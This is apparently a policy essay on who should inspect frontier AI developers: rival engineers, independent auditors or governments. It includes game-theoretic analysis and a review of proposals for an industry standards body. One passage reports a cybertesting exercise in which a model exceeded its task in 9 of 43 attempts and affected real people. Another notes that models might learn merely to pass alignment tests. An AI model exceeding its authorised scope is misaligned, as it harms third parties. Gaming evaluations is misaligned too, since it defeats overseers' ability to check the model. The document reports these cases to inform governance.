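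Google and Meta have also worked with METR, joining Anthropic and OpenAI in a month-long pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which studied the risk that AI agents inside the four companies might act against their developers' wishes. With few exceptions, which the report notes, the companies removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. All four competitors let the same outsider examine them at the same time, though they have never let one another do so.

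### Are the auditors independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

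Some auditors have also worked for developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write the October review, used to work at OpenAI, as did Brundage. Requiring a long wait before people move between developers and auditors would make auditors more independent but shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

Payment can also compromise an auditor's independence, because large fees from a developer give the auditor a reason to be lenient, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron. METR took no money from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Accenture takes payment from the company it evaluates. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

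METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too lenient, since it criticised Anthropic's reports in May, October and November 2026 on important points. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to return. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the officials whom regulators place inside banks, yet the comparison fails on this point because a bank cannot remove those officials.

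In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove wrong.

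Apollo's four claims at OpenAI are an attempt to address this problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them. This gives auditors something definite to check, but they may still lack a reliable way to check it, as would inspectors from a rival. Cotra's argument is therefore a reason to publish more evidence, whoever inspects.

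Auditors must also protect secrets. A group that works inside several developers is an attractive target, and its staff may later take jobs with one of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

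### What governments can see

In June 2026, a US executive order set up voluntary government reviews of new models, lasting up to 30 days before release. The government has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test or what happens when a model does badly. Thirty days is enough to test a model's hacking and biology skills, but it is much less than METR needed to answer one question about Anthropic's research. A review just before release also comes too late to catch harm done during training. Developers can also decline to take part.

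Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a research body rather than a regulator, and works with developers as a partner. It tests models without the usual safeguards, which carries risks. In one exercise, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

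The institute published a report on the incident in August and stopped connecting such tests to the internet by default. Its openness is encouraging, because the incident embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic. But outside testers can cause accidents as well as find them. Anthropic separately reported four break-ins, all during tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models online.

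Officials have more power in the European Union. The AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no auditor or competitor has. It can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, tell the developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, and fine a developer that refuses.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. They buy AI for their armed forces and spy agencies, and they want their own country's companies to win. An administration might overlook a risk at a favoured developer or use an inspection to punish one that had criticised it.

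### Rivals, auditors and officials compared

These ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| | Engineers from a rival | Independent auditors | Government inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Best at getting the most out of a model | Strong in a few small groups | Strong on weapons and security, and uneven elsewhere |
| Independence | Weak. Their employer competes with the host and may be inspected next | Moderate. They need the host's permission and sometimes its money | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure |
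| Secrecy | Worst. Their employer could use what they learn | Better, though one group may hold several developers' secrets | Good legal protection, but an obvious target for spies |
| Legal risk | Antitrust law, and trade secret suits | Low, if they do not pass information between developers | Lowest, especially when the law requires the inspection |
| Power to act | Peer pressure | Publication, subject to redaction | From none in a voluntary review to withdrawal of a model in the EU |

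Auditors are the best choice for most inspections, because they can see secrets that no developer would show a competitor. Governments are better placed to test models for weapons-related skills, since the test questions may be classified, and to make a company fix the problems auditors find. European competition law is another reason to use auditors, since developers who want to monitor each other may have to show that only a rival could do the job.

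Rivals' one real advantage is their engineers' experience of building frontier models. Auditing groups can hire such engineers when they leave a developer, but each hire adds to the personal ties that Gyges objects to.

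## What would a shared inspection body need to keep its members honest?

Inspectors who work for a rival of the inspected company can exaggerate faults to make it delay a product, or overlook faults in the hope that it will do the same for their employer. A rule that discourages one can encourage the other. For example, publishing every finding makes it harder for inspectors to hide a fault, but it also gives them more to gain by inventing one.

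### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, review each other. A strict review costs the reviewed firm 10 in repairs and delay, and earns the reviewer 4 in extra sales while its competitor is delayed. It also removes a chance *p* of an accident that would cost each firm 30. A lenient review has none of these effects.

If A reviews B only once, A gains 4 + 30*p* by being strict. That is positive even when *p* is zero, so A benefits from demanding repairs for a trivial fault. B loses 10 by making the repairs and saves 30*p*, so it would choose to make them only if *p* were above one in three.

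The calculation changes if B will treat A the way A treats B. When both are strict, each firm gains 4 + 30*p* as a reviewer and 30*p* − 10 as the firm under review, for a total of 60*p* − 6, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.1. If each firm has a fault with a 5 percent chance of causing an accident, strictness leaves each of them 3 worse off, so both prefer to say nothing.

Neither firm has counted the harm to anyone else. If an accident would also cost the public 300, repairs are worth making whenever *p* is above about 0.017, but firms that trade favours would overlook every fault with *p* between that level and 0.1. When *p* is 0.05, each lenient review saves the two firms a combined 3 and exposes the public to an expected loss of 15.

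The numbers are invented, and real firms would not know *p*. But the example fits the large audit firms, which expected to meet again and seem to have reviewed one another leniently. A reviewer is more likely to exaggerate faults when it has little to fear from being reviewed in return.

### When a shared reputation makes firms strict

In the example, an accident at B harms A and B equally because it damages a reputation they share, as Barnett and King found among chemical companies.

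The more the firms lose from each other's accidents, the stricter they want to be. If neither firm lost anything from the other's accidents, both would prefer leniency whenever *p* was below 0.2, twice the threshold in the example. If an accident at either firm sent the other new customers worth 10, the threshold would rise to 0.3.

A shared reputation gives members a reason to be strict with each other when a fault is fairly likely to cause an accident, nobody could hide the accident, and the public would blame every member for it. AI developers only partly meet these conditions. Customers know who makes ChatGPT and can switch to Claude after an ordinary failure, but a catastrophe would probably bring new restrictions on every developer.

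The same shared reputation can make firms lenient, because news of a bad review might hurt the reviewer's business too. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, for example, may have done more to protect its members' reputation than to protect the public.

### Which plans include inspection?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under SEC supervision.

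SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the companies had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. They had also not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

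The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted federal supervision. Under his July plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before release in the United States (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the tests found major risks (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026).

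Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration considered a similar body under the SEC. The draft order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new rules, and the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a federally supervised body that would set standards and oversee yearly audits by established audit firms. At first the auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Walker (2026) calls the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, a summary for Google's blog.

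*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for an inspection body. The body's permanent staff would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. They would also examine models that a developer uses only internally.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes inspection but no industry body. Developers would hire an outside auditor every year. Groups certified by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would also regularly assess the internal deployments, security and monitoring of developers with the most capable models. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

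In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that federal examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the outset, with a standing team like the one the Federal Reserve keeps on the largest banks. Private verifiers could help later, but ARI insists that they must not become a "self-regulating guild".

| Plan | Who would check | What they would check | Could they stop a release? |
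|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Outside auditors it certifies, and perhaps its own testers | Not settled | Not settled |
| Hassabis | The body's testers | New models, for hacking, biology and deception | Yes, once testing was compulsory |
| Google | Audit firms | Whether a company followed its own framework, and later perhaps its models | Not specified |
| Thomas | The body's permanent staff | Models and company practices | Yes |
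| OpenAI | CAISI and outside auditors | Models, internal use and security | No |
| ARI | Federal examiners, later with private verifiers | Models and company practices | Yes, by emergency order, for 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

None of these plans would have one developer's engineers inspect another developer, as INPO does with nuclear utilities. Musk's call for developers to review one another's models comes closer, as does Trout's suggestion that the Frontier Model Forum might grow into something like INPO.

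In an earlier article, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes turning the Forum into a regulator with legal powers. Despite the title, engineers on loan from developers would help write the audit rules but would not carry out the audits.

### Who should choose the reviewers?

The body should assign reviewers so that no two firms review each other. Suppose there are five developers, each reviewed once, and all five lose 30 each if any of them has an accident. Each firm is then better off with strict reviews for everyone whenever *p* is above 0.04. But two firms that review each other prefer to be lenient until *p* reaches 0.1, because they ignore the risk to the other three. When *p* is between 0.04 and 0.1, the group therefore has a reason to forbid deals that two members would like to make.

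The body needs to check reviews as well as assign reviewers, because with only five firms, the same firms will soon meet again as reviewer and reviewed, in one order or the other. Suppose an independent team repeats one review in four, and the body fines a reviewer 20 if the repeat shows that its verdict was wrong in either direction. Exaggerating a trivial fault then carries an expected fine of 5 and gains the reviewer only 4. In the original two-firm example, leniency also carries an expected fine of 5, which is more than a firm saves by it whenever *p* is above about 0.017. The fines work only if the second team is good enough to notice the mistake.

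ARI would build a similar check into its final phase. For each type of risk, two private verifiers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A marked difference between their assessments would trigger a review, and a dishonest verifier could lose its accreditation. Verifiers would also rotate.

Thomas would rely on permanent staff loyal to the body rather than to any developer, and estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that evaluators who sit beside a developer's employees and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Matching the developers' pay would reduce that temptation, as would a waiting period before staff could join a firm they had inspected.

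If rivals' engineers only collected evidence and the body's own staff gave the verdict, a reviewing firm would find it harder to turn a trivial fault into a long delay.

Thomas is more optimistic about the members. Rules burden some developers more than others, so some firm will always want the body to enforce a particular rule against its competitors. This reasoning holds for a single round, but the safeguard is weaker once competitors can respond by demanding enforcement of the rules that hurt that firm.

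### Who should see the findings?

Google would send final audit reports only to the supervising body, in confidence, and would limit auditors to "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as the summaries that developers publish with their models. This would protect trade secrets, but auditors could easily miss a test of hacking ability that gave the model too little time. OpenAI would have developers publish the government's findings about each model and explain how they responded. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a published review by at least one independent evaluator.

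Keeping inspection reports secret gives a reviewer less to gain from exaggerating a competitor's problems, because its salespeople cannot quote the report, though a competitor whose release is delayed may still lose customers. Secrecy also makes leniency harder to detect. A reasonable compromise would be to give the full findings to the developer and a government supervisor, and publish a short verdict once the developer has had time to respond.

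Google would also let a company deal with faults before the auditor finalises the report. That makes sense for a security hole, which nobody should publicise before it is fixed. But if the final report leaves out every repaired fault, a company that fails each year and then fixes the faults will look as good as one that never fails. The report should record both the original fault and the repair.

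### What should happen after a bad review?

The body could start with mild penalties. Thomas suggests extra tests for a borderline model and closer monitoring of a developer that keeps breaking the rules, leaving suspensions and large fines to the government. *Governing AI Without Agencies* lists membership, certification and market access as a private body's means of punishing firms. Expelling a member brings antitrust risk, so a voluntary body would do better to withhold certification under written rules.

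Heavier penalties can backfire if reviewers still trade favours. If the reviewed firm lost 14 instead of 10 from a strict review, both firms in the example would prefer leniency whenever *p* was below about 0.17. So the body needs independent reviewers before it raises penalties.

Collective punishment would make members care more about one another's faults. Thomas's earlier article discusses a scheme in which developers get protection from lawsuits by joining a certified private body, and can all lose that protection if one member's lapse leads to the body losing its certificate. If that added 20 to each firm's loss from an accident, leniency would be worthwhile only below 0.06. But members would also have more reason to help hide an accident.

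### Who can overrule the body, and who pays?

Someone outside the industry must be able to overrule the body when it is too lenient, and a developer must be able to appeal when it is too harsh. Under the plan in Thomas, a developer could appeal to the body's board, then to a federal agency and then to a court. The agency could write a rule itself if the body failed to, and could punish a developer that the body had let off.

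Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, which should keep out anyone either side distrusts. Thomas would also let only the board remove its members, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

FINRA's history shows that such safeguards need defending. Its board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and the public majority dates from a 1996 SEC enforcement action against its predecessor. In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority again.

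The SEC has also had to become more involved over time. In 1975 Congress gave it more power to change self-regulators' rules and review their disciplinary decisions, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. SAFA would start without a government supervisor, the part of the FINRA model that has done most to correct its failures.

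The body's funding should not depend on its members' goodwill. The accounting profession cut off funding to its own oversight board when the board began an awkward investigation. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. This would reduce any one developer's influence, and users of foreign models on American computers would contribute too. ARI would pass developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of a verifier's income from any one developer.

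### How could ratings carry weight?

A voluntary body could make its ratings matter by persuading others, such as insurers, to use them. INPO's scores affect what nuclear operators pay for insurance, and an AI insurer could likewise charge more for a developer that left serious faults unrepaired. But the insurer would care only about losses it had to cover. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million. An insurer with that limit would bear 0.5 percent of the cost of a $100 billion accident, so it might not demand enough precautions against one.

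The government could use its buying power to enforce standards. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Thomas thinks the president could already require federal suppliers to meet standards that an industry body writes and CAISI approves. The president could also use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would be exempt from antitrust law.

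Stock exchanges are another possibility. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the exchange has asked the SEC to approve standards requiring companies to have their AI safeguards independently examined each year and to report on them publicly. A developer that disliked such a rule could list its shares elsewhere.

A regulator has the most leverage, since it can treat a bad rating from the body as grounds for its own inspection. It should also inspect some well-rated developers at random. Otherwise, a lenient body could shield every developer from the regulator's inspections by rating them all well.

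### What if some developers stay out?

A developer that stays out avoids the cost of repairs and can win customers while members delay their models. If it has an accident, that can also damage the reputation of members who had no chance to prevent it. SpaceXAI is not among SAFA's founders, but it might join because Musk supports peer testing. 李 reported that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the standards body.

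Members might accept the disadvantage if only one small developer stayed out, but if a leading developer did, each member would have to weigh every delay against the customers it could lose. A trusted certificate would help members keep some of those customers and make the public less likely to blame them for a non-member's accident. To address the remaining disadvantage, Thomas relies on compulsory membership, so that no American developer can gain by avoiding the rules.

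Chinese developers are harder to include. Thomas argues that foreign companies should have to follow the rules without voting on them or examining American models, partly because their staff could not get security clearances. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the body had certified it. Determined individuals would get around this restriction, but Thomas expects it to work better for businesses, which account for most use. Google hopes that governments will eventually recognise each other's approvals.

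Open-weight models have to be inspected before publication, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them afterwards. Khan (2026), whose critique of OpenAI's plan is also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the developer also cannot see what happens to the model after release, so a duty to report incidents would miss most of them.

For these models, Thomas would put the duty on American companies that offer them to users. The companies could use only models on a public register of those that had passed, and would have to declare that they had not weakened the models' safeguards. A voluntary body could not impose these requirements. If its members agreed to keep uncertified models off their cloud services, they could face the same boycott accusation as they would for expelling a member.

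### Could membership shut out newcomers?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them. His company competes with theirs, but the complaint is fair if three developers set the standards and customers then demand compliance from everyone.

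The cost of an inspection is probably a minor barrier. ARI would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale few models reach, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A $1 million audit would be at most 1 percent of that spending. Khan worries more about where the threshold is set and who pays, because a start-up would face compliance costs just as it tries to reach the frontier. Delay could hurt a start-up more than fees, since it may have only one model to sell.

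Thomas would have the government draw the line, because established members would gain from drawing it in the wrong place. Members would elect the industry's board representatives, which would make it harder for any one firm to push through a rule that mainly hurt its competitors. But with perhaps a dozen members, the largest could still dominate the elections.

A newcomer also has the most to fear from rival inspectors. In the worked example, firms hold back from strict reviews because they expect the same treatment in return. A newcomer with no inspectors reviewing other firms cannot return the treatment it receives, so its reviewers are in the single-round case, where strictness always benefits them. It would also be showing its methods to companies with far more computing power to exploit them. The body's own staff should therefore review newcomers, with appeals heard by people who work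 for none of the members.
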